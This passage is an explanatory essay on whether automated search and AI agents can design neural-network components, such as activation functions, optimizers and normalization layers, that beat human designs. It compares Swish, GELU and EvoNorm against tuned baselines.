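# Can machine-designed components surpass human-designed ones? Automated discovery of AI building blocks

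## What are a neural network's building blocks, and what counts as a better one?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as the probabilities that the photograph shows a dog or a bear. What it computes depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A classroom example can have a dozen, and a large language model can have more than a trillion. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the parameters by running through examples and slightly adjusting each parameter in the direction that reduces the network's error.

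People choose the structure that holds a neural network's parameters and the procedure that adjusts them, and build both from components. A component is a reusable part of a neural network or its training: an activation function, layer, architecture, optimizer or training objective. People invented most of the components now in use. Researchers were already trying to automate the invention of components in the late 1980s, but this became a mainstream line of research only after about 2016.

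### One training step

Training repeats three stages, called feedforward, backpropagation and optimization in *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Wesselink, Grooten and colleagues, 2025). We can see where each component is used by working through a small network by hand. It has two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output, and its numbers are invented.

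Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1. Each middle neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights, sums the products and adds one more parameter, its bias. With both biases at 0, a neuron with weights 1 and −1 computes 1, and a neuron with weights −1 and 1 computes −1. Together the two neurons form a layer. Such a layer computes xWᵀ + b, where x is the row of inputs, W the table of weights and b the row of biases.

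Each result then passes through an activation function, a fixed nonlinear formula, meaning its graph isn't a straight line. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the 1 stays and the −1 becomes 0. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) explains to beginners that a negative bias then works as a threshold, so the neuron outputs zero unless the weighted sum exceeds the size of the bias. Without activation functions, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of linear formulas is equivalent to a single linear formula.

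The output neuron has weights 3 and 2, so it computes 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3.

Deeper networks usually include normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them. Batch normalization takes one neuron's values across a batch of examples, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a scale γ and a shift β, both parameters learned during training: y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β. This can make training faster and more stable. A network's architecture is the number, types and sizes of its layers and how they connect. Some architectures have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer to a later one.

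Suppose a network outputs 3 when the right answer is 5. The training objective, or loss function, turns this error into a single number for training to reduce. Squared error gives (3 − 5)² = 4. Language models mostly train on cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Researchers compare finished models by validation loss, the average prediction error on data the model did not train on, where lower is better.

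Backpropagation works backwards from the loss to compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each parameter were increased slightly. For the output weight of 3, the gradient is 2 × (3 − 5) × 1 = −4, so raising the weight slightly would lower the loss. For the other output weight, the gradient is 0 because the neuron feeding it had an output of 0.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new parameter values. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size, called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 3 to 3.4, and if nothing else changes, the loss drops from 4 to 2.56. At 0.5, the network would hit the target of 5 exactly. At 1, it would overshoot to 7, and the loss would be back at 4. The optimizer and the gradient are the same in all three cases, so the learning rate alone determines how well the step works.

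Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, describe AdamW as the long-dominant optimizer for pretraining, the costly first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Its rule is

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − ηλw

where η is the learning rate, m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by an amount that λ controls. People devised AdamW. A rival named Lion came out of an automated search.

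Wesselink and colleagues derive the equations for this whole loop but do not cover the choice of architecture. In the field generally, researchers can compute gradients with calculus, but they have no comparable method for choosing an activation function or optimizer, so they rely largely on trial and error.

### How a search works

A program can search for new designs by trial and error. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides automated architecture search into three parts: a search space, which is the set of candidate designs the procedure can express; a method for proposing candidates from that space; and a method for scoring them. The same division fits a search for any other component.

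A search space can contain a huge number of networks that differ in only a few ways. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), a program chose the filter height, filter width and number of filters for each layer of an image classifier, with four options for each. That gives 64 possible layers and about 10²⁷ possible fifteen-layer networks, before counting the connections between layers. But Zoph and Le fixed ReLU and batch normalization in advance for every network, so the search could not have found a new activation function.

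Most of the money in a search goes to scoring candidates. Training every candidate in full on the target task, the problem that matters, would usually be far too expensive. In most searches, researchers instead score candidates on a proxy task, a smaller and cheaper training problem, and hope that the ranking holds on the target task. *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes searches for improvements to a small language model that scored candidates on 2% or 5% of the training data, promoted the promising ones to about 10%, and fully trained only those that passed. Each search completed 100 rounds of proposals, compared with 14 for searches that had the same total computing budget but trained every candidate on all the data.

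As for proposing candidates, three methods dominate.

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a numerical reward. Zoph and Le had one network, the controller, write out a design as a sequence of choices. They trained the resulting network and used its accuracy on data held back from training as the controller's reward. Designs that scored above a running average of earlier scores became more probable in later rounds, and those that scored below it became less probable. They trained and scored 12,800 networks this way.

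Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. It picks a good one as the parent, alters it (by adding or removing a layer, for example), and trains and scores the offspring. The offspring then joins the population, often replacing the worst or oldest member. Elsken and colleagues trace the use of evolutionary search for designing neural networks back to 1989. The alterations used to be random, but in newer systems a language model makes them by rewriting the parent's code. *The Little Scientist* (2026) traces this approach to FunSearch, a program for mathematical discovery.

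An AI agent is a language model that writes code, runs experiments and chooses the next step by itself. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents state a hypothesis, edit the training code, submit it to an outside evaluator, and read the result, including any crashes, before proposing again. No person chose a proposal or repaired a failed run in the 1,197 trials, 45 of which produced an improvement worth keeping. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the researcher Andrej Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days.

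The methods can also be combined. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting architecture and the search space around it, and a conventional algorithm then searches that space.

### Four standards for "better"

Any of these searches ends with a winner, since something always scores highest. Whether the winner is better than what people already had can mean at least four things, each harder to achieve than the one before:

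1. It beats a default design on the proxy task.
2. It beats a tuned baseline, the existing human design with its settings adjusted as carefully as the challenger's.
3. It keeps its lead on other tasks and at larger scale, with bigger models and more data.
4. The developers of leading models adopt it.

A component can pass the first standard and fail the second. Suppose a search proposes a new activation function that is ReLU multiplied by two. The researchers train a small network with each function at the usual learning rate of 0.1, and the new one reaches a lower validation loss, 3.31 against 3.40. Somebody then tries other learning rates for both functions.

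| Learning rate | Loss with ReLU | Loss with doubled ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| 0.1 (default) | 3.40 | 3.31 |
| 0.2 | 3.34 | 3.33 |
| 0.4 | 3.30 | 3.41 |

At its best setting ReLU reaches 3.30, while the doubled function never gets below 3.31. Doubling the function doesn't let a network compute anything new, because doubling the next layer's weights does the same thing. It makes each training step on those weights have a larger effect. The default learning rate was too low, and the search indirectly raised it.

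A new component's apparent advantage can shrink once both it and the baseline are tuned. Muon, a human-designed optimizer introduced in 2024, updates each table of weights as a whole, whereas AdamW adjusts each number separately. A later variant weakens Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared this variant with ordinary Muon on very small language models. The variant appeared to cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.52 when both used the same settings, but by only 1.03 after Xin tuned each one. The remaining advantage was probably not luck, since the variant won all four paired runs. It also grew somewhat with model size, though Xin had only single runs at the larger sizes.

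Tuning a baseline properly takes a lot of work. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that should be tuned for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to the numerical precision, and recommends comparable tuning budgets for the baseline and the new optimizer. Copying one optimizer's settings to another can just as easily hurt the new optimizer. Wen and colleagues found that Lion did best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. They also took a training recipe that several optimizer papers had used as their baseline, changed only the learning rate, and got up to a twofold speedup, the same gain that many new optimizers had claimed over AdamW.

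Whether a new component counts as better depends on which existing one it is compared with, even before any tuning. In *Towards Automated Machine Learning Research*, Ardeshir (2025) had language models write activation functions for a fixed two-layer network and tested them on small datasets. When the prompt asked for something unusual, the functions beat a given existing function about 51% of the time and the best existing one 25% of the time.

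The third standard removes more candidates, but not consistently. Wen and colleagues measured speedups over a well-tuned AdamW of up to 1.4 times for models of 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), however, reports a newer Muon variant that keeps a 20–30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, with a gap that widens as training goes on. Changing the task can reduce a gain as much as changing the model's size. Peng and colleagues also searched for better objectives for training a model to write code, and their best find improved on the standard objective by 6.6% on the problems used to select it. On 632 fresh problems, the best candidate solved 23.10%, against 23.26% for the standard objective. The difference is about one problem, so the two objectives did about equally well.

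Adoption is the hardest standard for a component to meet, but also the noisiest measure of its quality. A developer about to spend a fortune on one training run has every reason to check a component first, so adoption provides evidence that a benchmark does not. In 2025 Wen and colleagues could name one notable exception to the general lack of interest in new optimizers, the Chinese model Kimi K2, which used a version of Muon. By late 2026 Xin could add Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters. But good components can go unused because they are awkward to implement or the old one is good enough, and companies do not always publish what they use.

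Novelty is separate from the other four questions and depends on whether people would have found the component anyway. A design can be clearly better even if a competent researcher would have tried it within the year, and a very strange design can be useless. A 2017 search found the activation function Swish, but people had already written down the formula for its usual form. Ning and colleagues say their own agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally new as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Novelty is harder to settle than the other four questions because nobody can rerun the history of the field without the search to see what people would have found.

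The dispute is over how well machine-designed components compare with human-designed ones so far, and how much better they can get. Optimists think automated search can find designs that people would not consider, and they cite components it has already produced. Sceptics reply that many reported gains come from comparisons with weak baselines or tests on small models, within search spaces that people designed, and that the leading models still consist mostly of human-designed components.

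## Why expect search to find what people miss?

Automated search can out-invent people only if there are good components that people would not have tried. The case for expecting this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The space of possible components is vast.
2. People have tried very little of it, and they favour designs that are smooth, simple or easy to explain.
3. Programs can test thousands of candidates and need not share those preferences.
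4. Therefore some good designs lie where only programs will look.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that good designs are common enough outside the familiar region for a search to find one.

### Origins of the argument

The idea of automating the discovery of learning algorithms goes back to at least 1987. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) notes that people invented the most widely used learning algorithms and asks whether a program could learn better ones. Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis used evolutionary search to improve programs, then applied the search to itself to improve how it altered them. Neural networks that could inspect and change their own learning rule followed in 1992. A 1994 design could also change how it modified itself, and kept only the changes that continued to raise its reward per unit of time. By Schmidhuber's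 estimate, computation cost about 100 million times more in 1987 than it does now, so nobody could test these methods on anything like a modern network.

Schmidhuber's work made automated invention conceivable but gave little reason to think machines would be better at it than people. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) offers a reason from history. In 1997, massive search beat chess methods built on human understanding of the game, and the same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, a method that can turn more of it into better performance eventually overtakes one that depends on what people know. He applies this to the discovery of good approximations to a complicated world: "the search for them should be by our methods,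 not by us".

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) turns the lesson into a research programme. Clune lists more than 50 building blocks that researchers were working on by hand, from convolution to optimizers, and asks how long it would take to find the right version of each and make them all work together. Clune's alternative is an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns the architectures, learning rules and training environments. As evidence that this can work, Clune points to biological evolution, which produced the human mind without a designer.

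Clune also concedes that evolution used an enormous amount of computation and that hand-built systems will probably stay ahead in the near to middle term. Search can also fail when improving the score leads away from the best solution, a problem called deception. Rewarding engineers for heating food ever faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. A component that improves performance only after several other parts of the network change would be hard to find for the same reason.

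Neither Sutton nor Clune says when machine design should surpass human design, so the small number of successes so far cannot refute them. Sutton also cites only cases where computation won, which makes it hard to judge how often it does.

### Learned features and learned components

Sutton and Clune both use computer vision as an example, and *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization* (Bingham, 2023) extends the comparison to activation functions. Early vision programs relied on features that engineers wrote by hand. A simple one is an edge detector, a 3 × 3 grid of numbers with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The program multiplies each number by the brightness of the matching pixel in a 3 × 3 patch of the image, then adds up the products. The sum is 30 if the pixels have brightness 0 in the left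 column and 10 in the right, and 0 if all nine are equally bright.

Engineers designed much more elaborate features than this, such as SIFT and HOG, and used a learning algorithm to combine them. In a convolutional network, which slides small grids like this one across an image, the nine numbers are parameters that are set by training. From about 2012, networks that learned their own features outperformed those using hand-made ones. Clune expects the same to happen with the components of the learning system itself.

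The analogy has an important weakness. Training can learn features because every number in every grid has a gradient, but most choices of component have none. A designer can't move slightly from an arctangent toward a maximum and see whether the loss starts to fall, so the choice has to be made by trial and error.

There are exceptions. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, gave the function Swish an adjustable number, β, which training can set along with the weights. Schmidhuber's 1992 networks used gradients to learn their own learning rule, and some architecture searches use gradients too. But in cases like Swish, a person or another search must first supply a formula with an adjustable number.

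Sutton notes that modern vision networks dropped SIFT but kept convolution, which people designed. Convolution made it possible to learn features, so this history is better evidence for learning parameters than for automating the design of components.

### How many activation functions are there?

Activation functions are easy to count because each takes in one number and returns one number. Ramachandran and colleagues built theirs from a small unit that applies one function to the input, applies another function to the same input, and combines the two results. Bingham, Macke and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions*, adopted the unit with 24 one-input functions, such as x², sin(x) and the constant 0, and 6 two-input functions: sum, difference, product, quotient, maximum and minimum. The number of possible units is

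24 × 24 × 6 = 3,456.

Choosing x, 0 and the maximum gives max(x, 0), which is ReLU.

Now nest the unit once, by feeding the outputs of two units into a third. Each of the three has 3,456 forms, so the number of possibilities is

3,456³ = 41,278,242,816.

This counts formulas, and many formulas describe the same function. ReLU appears in more than a dozen forms among the 3,456, for instance as x − min(x, 0). Swapping the inputs of a sum, product, maximum or minimum also leaves the function unchanged, and removing those duplicates alone cuts the 3,456 to at most 2,352. The nested space still has far too many candidates to test one by one. Bingham and colleagues spent about 2,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on some 500 candidates, or four hours each. At that rate, testing all 41 billion would take one processor about 19 million years.

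So the first premise holds, but it undermines the third. A program that tests 500 candidates has seen about one in 83 million, which is hardly better coverage than people manage. Whether it finds anything depends on how common good functions are. Suppose the program picks at random and can recognise a better function without error:

| Share of formulas better than the best human design | Number of better formulas in the space | Chance that 500 random picks include one |
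|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 413 million | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 million | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 41,000 | 0.05% |

In the last row the space holds 41,000 improvements and the search will almost certainly miss them all.

The available evidence suggests that good activation functions are a minority but not extremely rare. Bingham and Miikkulainen (2023), in *Efficient Activation Function Optimization through Surrogate Modeling*, trained three kinds of network with each of 2,913 systematically generated functions. The results were heavily skewed towards failed training, where the network did no better than guessing, but many functions performed well. These results don't show how many would beat the best existing design.

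Searching a larger space did not clearly help. Bingham and colleagues tested their functions on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The best function from the small space averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the best they found in the larger, nested space and 73.2% for ReLU. They had tried every formula in the small space but almost none of those in the nested space, which may well contain better functions. Ramachandran and colleagues searched spaces of up to about a trillion formulas and found that complicated functions consistently did worse than simple ones. Their best functions used only one or two units.

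How a search uses its scores can matter more than how many candidates it tests. When Bingham and colleagues drew 500 functions at random from the nested space, none of the top three beat ReLU. Evolutionary search with the same number of trials found functions that did, but only when it scored candidates by loss instead of accuracy. In both versions, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to e raised to the power of its score. With accuracy as the score, a function that reached 90% was only 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one that reached 10%. With the negative of the loss as the score, a function with a loss of 0.01 was about 21,800 times as likely to be chosen as one with a loss of 10.

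### What people try and what they skip

Kunc and Kléma (2024) catalogued 400 activation functions in *Three Decades of Activations*. One evolutionary run can test more than that, but this does not establish that people have sampled very little, because nobody knows how many other functions researchers tried and dropped without publishing.

Sceptics can also reply that the research community is already a large parallel search, in which many groups propose variations, test them on different problems and build on what worked for others. Kunc and Kléma's survey shows that this search wastes effort, since researchers keep presenting existing functions as new. The arctangent, for example, reappeared in a comparison of activation functions some twenty years after its first use in a network. The repetition could mean that researchers share a narrow taste, or that there are few good simple functions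 and competent people keep arriving at them.

Bingham and Miikkulainen take the first view. They write that researchers design functions to have properties such as smoothness and monotonicity (always rising or always falling). These properties have proved useful, but "design biases" and the small number of functions a person can consider still limit human designers.

Some of the bias probably reflects knowledge of what works. Many of the best functions in the 2020 search were smooth and monotonic, like the hand-made ones. The winner from the small space, arctan(x) · min(x, 0), looks odd as a formula, but it is 0 for every positive input and rises as the input becomes more negative, so it is roughly a mirrored ReLU with a rounded corner. The mirroring makes little difference, because a network can reverse the signs of the weights that feed the function. A person could have reached this function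 by smoothing ReLU, although Bingham and colleagues describe their evolved functions as unlikely to be discovered manually.

Theory can also lead people directly to rare good designs. The logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function that was once standard, has a slope of at most 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so ten sigmoids in a row can shrink a gradient to less than a millionth of its size. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, which avoids this shrinkage. A person who understands this can reject a whole family of functions without training any networks.

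But a rule like this can persist after the conditions that made it true have changed. Swish has a slope below 1 for inputs under about 1.25, yet deep networks trained well with it, and Ramachandran and colleagues concluded that preserving gradients may no longer be a distinct advantage in modern architectures. In one task, Bingham and Miikkulainen's search later found a sigmoid-shaped function that beat every existing function they compared it with. This is about the best evidence that people overlooked useful activation functions, since researchers had largely abandoned that shape for a reason that was once good but had weakened.

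Ramachandran and colleagues' search also repeatedly produced functions built from sines and cosines, which earlier researchers had barely explored, but the results were less impressive. With one of these functions, cos(x) − x, one of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 93.8% with ReLU. The other two networks were more accurate with ReLU.

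The rest of the network also reflects old design choices. Bingham's dissertation calls overcoming earlier human design biases perhaps the biggest challenge in automating machine learning, and gives the example of dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. Its inventors designed it with the ReLU activation function in mind, and it needs modification to work with another activation function, SELU. A search that changes one component at a time therefore tests each new component in a network that suits the old one. The people running the search usually also choose the parts it can combine.

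Programs can use theory too. Bingham and Miikkulainen measured how sensitive an untrained network's predictions were to changes in its parameters, and this measure identified most of the failing functions before any training. By combining it with the shape of each function, they found good candidates among 425,896 functions after only tens of training runs. Such guidance weakens the objection that good designs are too rare for a search to find, though people had to work out what to measure.

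### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematics gives stronger evidence that a machine can depart from human habits. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture as roughly the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

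In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reported the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a redundant way of writing out a solution so that a few spot checks will expose an error. Moshkovitz found that the proof used neither the long code nor the short code, two known codes. It used what she called "a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction that she compared to the work of aliens. Aaronson also highlighted a faster method of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) that took a completely different approach from earlier methods.

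Experts had not thought of these constructions, though people might still have solved the problems without them. Moshkovitz still suspects that a proof exists using a more natural code, and three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own while rumours of the AI proof were circulating. The results also varied in originality. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) assessed some of them individually and noted that a major paper on the Riemann zeta function described its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. An earlier AI result, a May 2026 counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People substantially improved on it within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

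The mathematical results also offer little support for the premise about testing thousands of candidates. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues take this to rule out the huge teams of agents used in some earlier work. The model seems to have succeeded more by reasoning its way to unfamiliar ideas than by testing many candidates. If that ability carries over to designing components, it favours AI agents over older search methods.

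How far this carries over depends on how well results can be checked. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. It either accepts or rejects a proof, and its verdict is the same each time, however unfamiliar the construction. Even so, by 10 October only 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean certificate, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so most attempts failed, but a checker makes failures easy to discard.

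Nothing comparable exists for components. Bingham and colleagues trained their network 50 times with ReLU and 50 times with their best function, and the one-point difference in average accuracy was clear. But their statistics imply that single runs with the same function typically varied by about half a point. With that much noise, a true advantage of 0.1 points would take about 200 runs of each function to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Comparing two functions this way with full-length runs would take about 6,400 GPU-hours, three times as many as the whole evolutionary search used. A search can't do that many runs for every candidate, so it often promotes candidates that scored well by luck.

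A proof also stays true, whereas a component's value depends on the network around it, the data and the scale. For example, the new matrix multiplication method multiplies two n × n matrices in a number of steps that grows as n^2.25, compared with about n^2.37 for earlier methods, and a proof can settle that permanently. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a faster method would be valuable. But earlier methods with record exponents had so much overhead that they were slower at practical sizes, and only timing the new one on real hardware would show whether it has the same problem.

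## Has search found better activation functions and normalization layers?

Swish is the best-known component found by automated search. Ramachandran and colleagues at Google published it in October 2017, and it did better than ReLU on all nine models they tested. But others had already published its usual form, and on most of the large image networks at least one older hand-designed function did just as well.

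### Swish

The search built formulas from 25 functions with one input and 10 functions with two. It tried every formula in the smallest search spaces and used a controller like Zoph and Le's in the larger ones. The proxy task was to train a small image classifier, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with the candidate function in place of ReLU.

The researchers then put the eight best new functions into three larger networks. Two of the eight matched or beat ReLU in all three: max(x, σ(x)) and Swish, which is

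f(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, so for positive β Swish multiplies each input by a fraction that grows with the input. β sets how abruptly that fraction changes. At β = 0 Swish is x/2, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. Training can set β, or the designer can fix it, usually at 1. The last column below shows GELU, a similar function that people designed.

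| Input x | ReLU | Swish (β = 1) | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.97 | 5.00 |

The harder test was ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Ramachandran and colleagues compared Swish with ReLU and six other hand-designed functions, trying three learning rates for each and keeping the best. The figures are the percentage of validation images that each network classified correctly, using the median where there were three runs.

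| Network | ReLU | Best other hand-made function | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 72.0 | 74.2 (PReLU) | 74.2 |
| Mobile NASNet-A | 73.6 | 74.7 (PReLU) | 74.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.4 | 78.7 (Softplus) | 78.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 79.2 | 79.6 (Softplus) | 79.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.6 | 80.2 (Softplus) | 80.2 |

PReLU is ReLU with a trainable slope for negative inputs, and Softplus, log(1 + e^x), is a smoothed ReLU. Against the better of these, Swish wins once, ties three times and loses once. That comparison is slightly biased against Swish, because it uses the strongest of six rivals, chosen after the results were known, and no rival was as dependable. Softplus did badly at translation, scoring 23.6 on a standard test where Swish scored 27.6 and ReLU 27.8. But when Bingham and colleagues swapped Swish into an image network without changing any other setting, some of the 25 runs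 stalled, and its average accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 73.2% for ReLU.

### SiLU, GELU and the value of a rediscovery

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, had reached almost the same curve by reasoning about dropout. Dropout multiplies a neuron's value by 0 or 1 at random, while ReLU does so depending on the value's sign. They combined the two by multiplying x by 1 with probability Φ(x), the chance that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below x, and by 0 otherwise. The average result is x · Φ(x), which is GELU. An input of 1 is kept 84% of the time, so GELU turns it into 0.84. The current version of their paper offers x · σ(1.702x) as a quick approximation, which is Swish with β fixed at 1.702.

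Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya proposed x · σ(x) in February 2017, eight months before Swish, in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. This function, now usually called SiLU, is Swish with β = 1, as Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge.

Swish and GELU each did better in the comparison run by their own designers. Ramachandran and colleagues found Swish ahead of GELU on eight models and level on the ninth, while Hendrycks and Gimpel report that x · σ(x), a form of Swish, did worse than GELU. Bingham and Miikkulainen, who designed neither function, ran both ten times in each of three networks in *Discovering Parametric Activation Functions* (2020). Swish was ahead in two networks and GELU in one, by about half a point at most.

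The rediscovery is decent evidence that the search method works, because the program had no information from the earlier papers and still produced a function that people had reached by other routes. The search space helped, since one of its ten two-input functions was σ(x₁) · x₂, and making Swish only required substituting βx for x₁ and x for x₂. The result can't support the claim that search finds functions people miss, because people had found this one twice in the previous sixteen months. The search added the trainable β, but that gained 0.2 points over β = 1 on Mobile NASNet-A and nothing on the other four ImageNet networks. The broad testing was probably the more useful contribution, since Elfwing and colleagues had proposed SiLU only for reinforcement learning.

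### EvoNorm

Activation functions usually sit next to normalization layers, but earlier researchers designed the two separately. *Evolving Normalization-Activation Layers* (Liu, Brock and colleagues, 2020) used evolutionary search to find a single layer that does both jobs. Each candidate combined up to ten operations, including basic arithmetic, functions such as the sigmoid, and averages and standard deviations over chosen parts of the data.

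Very few such combinations work. Liu and colleagues tried 5,000 at random, and none beat batch normalization followed by ReLU. Most did no better than guessing. So every candidate first had to pass two quick tests. The first trained a network for only 100 steps and rejected the candidate if accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 20%, twice the accuracy of guessing. This test alone made the search up to about a hundred times faster.

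The second test checked for instability by adjusting the network's weights, for up to 100 steps, to make the gradient as large as possible. It rejected a candidate if the gradient's size passed 100 million, and many candidates reached that limit in fewer than five steps. The search then trained the remaining candidates in three different networks, because a layer that worked in one often failed completely in another.

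One of the winners, EvoNorm-B0, computes

y = γ · x / max(s_batch, v·x + s_image) + β.

Here s_batch is the standard deviation of a channel (one of a layer's feature maps) across the whole batch, s_image is the channel's standard deviation within a single image, and γ, β and v are trainable. Suppose both standard deviations are 1, v and γ are 1, and β is 0. Inputs of −3 and −1 come out unchanged, while 1 becomes 1/2, 3 becomes 3/4 and 9 becomes 9/10. The division makes the layer nonlinear, so it needs no separate activation function. The layer also doesn't subtract the mean, which hand-designed normalization layers usually do.

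The formula looks strange, but in this example its curve, flipped upside down and left to right, has the same general shape as ELU, a hand-designed function from 2015. The flipped curve leaves positive inputs unchanged and levels off for negative ones, and the neighbouring weights can undo both flips. Unlike ELU, the formula also depends on the rest of the image and batch. That dependence matters here, because training collapsed when Liu and colleagues removed either standard deviation from the formula.

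They ran the search on CIFAR-10, chose the final layers on ImageNet images set aside for the purpose, and then compared accuracy on ImageNet:

| Network | Batch norm + ReLU | Batch norm + Swish | EvoNorm-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.3 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| ResNet-50, improved training | 77.7 | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| MnasNet | 74.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
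| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 83.6 |

EvoNorm-B0 beats batch normalization with ReLU in five of six rows and ties in the last. Replacing ReLU with Swish in the baseline removes most of the lead. The true gap may be larger, because Liu and colleagues took every setting from networks built around batch normalization and did not retune them for EvoNorm.

The layer also helped on a task that the search did not use. It scored 44.0 on the standard precision measure for locating objects in photographs, compared with 43.1 for Swish and 42.1 for batch normalization with ReLU. In an image generator, it improved one quality measure and worsened another.

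A second search excluded statistics taken over the whole batch, which are unreliable when batches are small. Its best layer, EvoNorm-S0, has Swish's formula in its numerator. With four images per processor, ResNet-50 reached 76.5% accuracy with EvoNorm-S0 and 70.9% with batch normalization and ReLU. But pairing Swish with group normalization, an existing hand-made layer, also gave 76.5%. According to Liu and colleagues, hardly anyone had explored that pairing, so the search at least drew attention to a good combination. In MobileNetV2, EvoNorm-S0 did better than the pairing, with 74.0% against 73.1%.

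### Functions made for one network

Swish and EvoNorm were intended as general-purpose components. Bingham and Miikkulainen argue that the best results come from tailoring the activation function to the network. The best function differs between networks and is hard to work out by hand, but researchers can rerun a search program for each new network.

Their method splits the work. Evolution chooses the form of the function, and ordinary training sets up to three adjustable numbers inside it, separately for each channel. They ran it on three image classifiers, testing 1,000 functions per network at a cost of about 1,000 GPU-hours each. These are the average accuracies on CIFAR-100 over ten runs:

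| Activation function | Wide ResNet (WRN-10-4) | ResNet-v1-56 | ResNet-v2-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 71.5 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| Evolved for the Wide ResNet | **73.2** | 18.6 | 45.9 |
| Evolved for ResNet-v1-56 | 70.3 | **71.0** | 74.4 |
| Evolved for ResNet-v2-56 | 71.4 | 70.0 | **75.6** |
| Best hand-made function in the comparison | 72.9 | 70.8 | 75.5 |

The evolved functions are tailored to their networks. The one evolved for the Wide ResNet, log(σ(αx)) · β · arcsinh(x), gains 1.7 points there but performs very badly on the other two networks. However, the last row weakens the argument for evolving functions, because trying the existing functions on each network and keeping the best would give more than 80% of the improvement over ReLU. An evolved function beat every human-designed one by a statistically significant margin only on the Wide ResNet.

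On ResNet-v1-56, even that small lead depends on how the hand-made functions are set up. PReLU scored 69.8% in the main comparison, where every neuron had its own trainable slope, but 71.4% with one slope per layer. The evolved function scored 71.0%. The 0.4-point difference is within the noise, but it leaves the evolved function with no advantage on that network.

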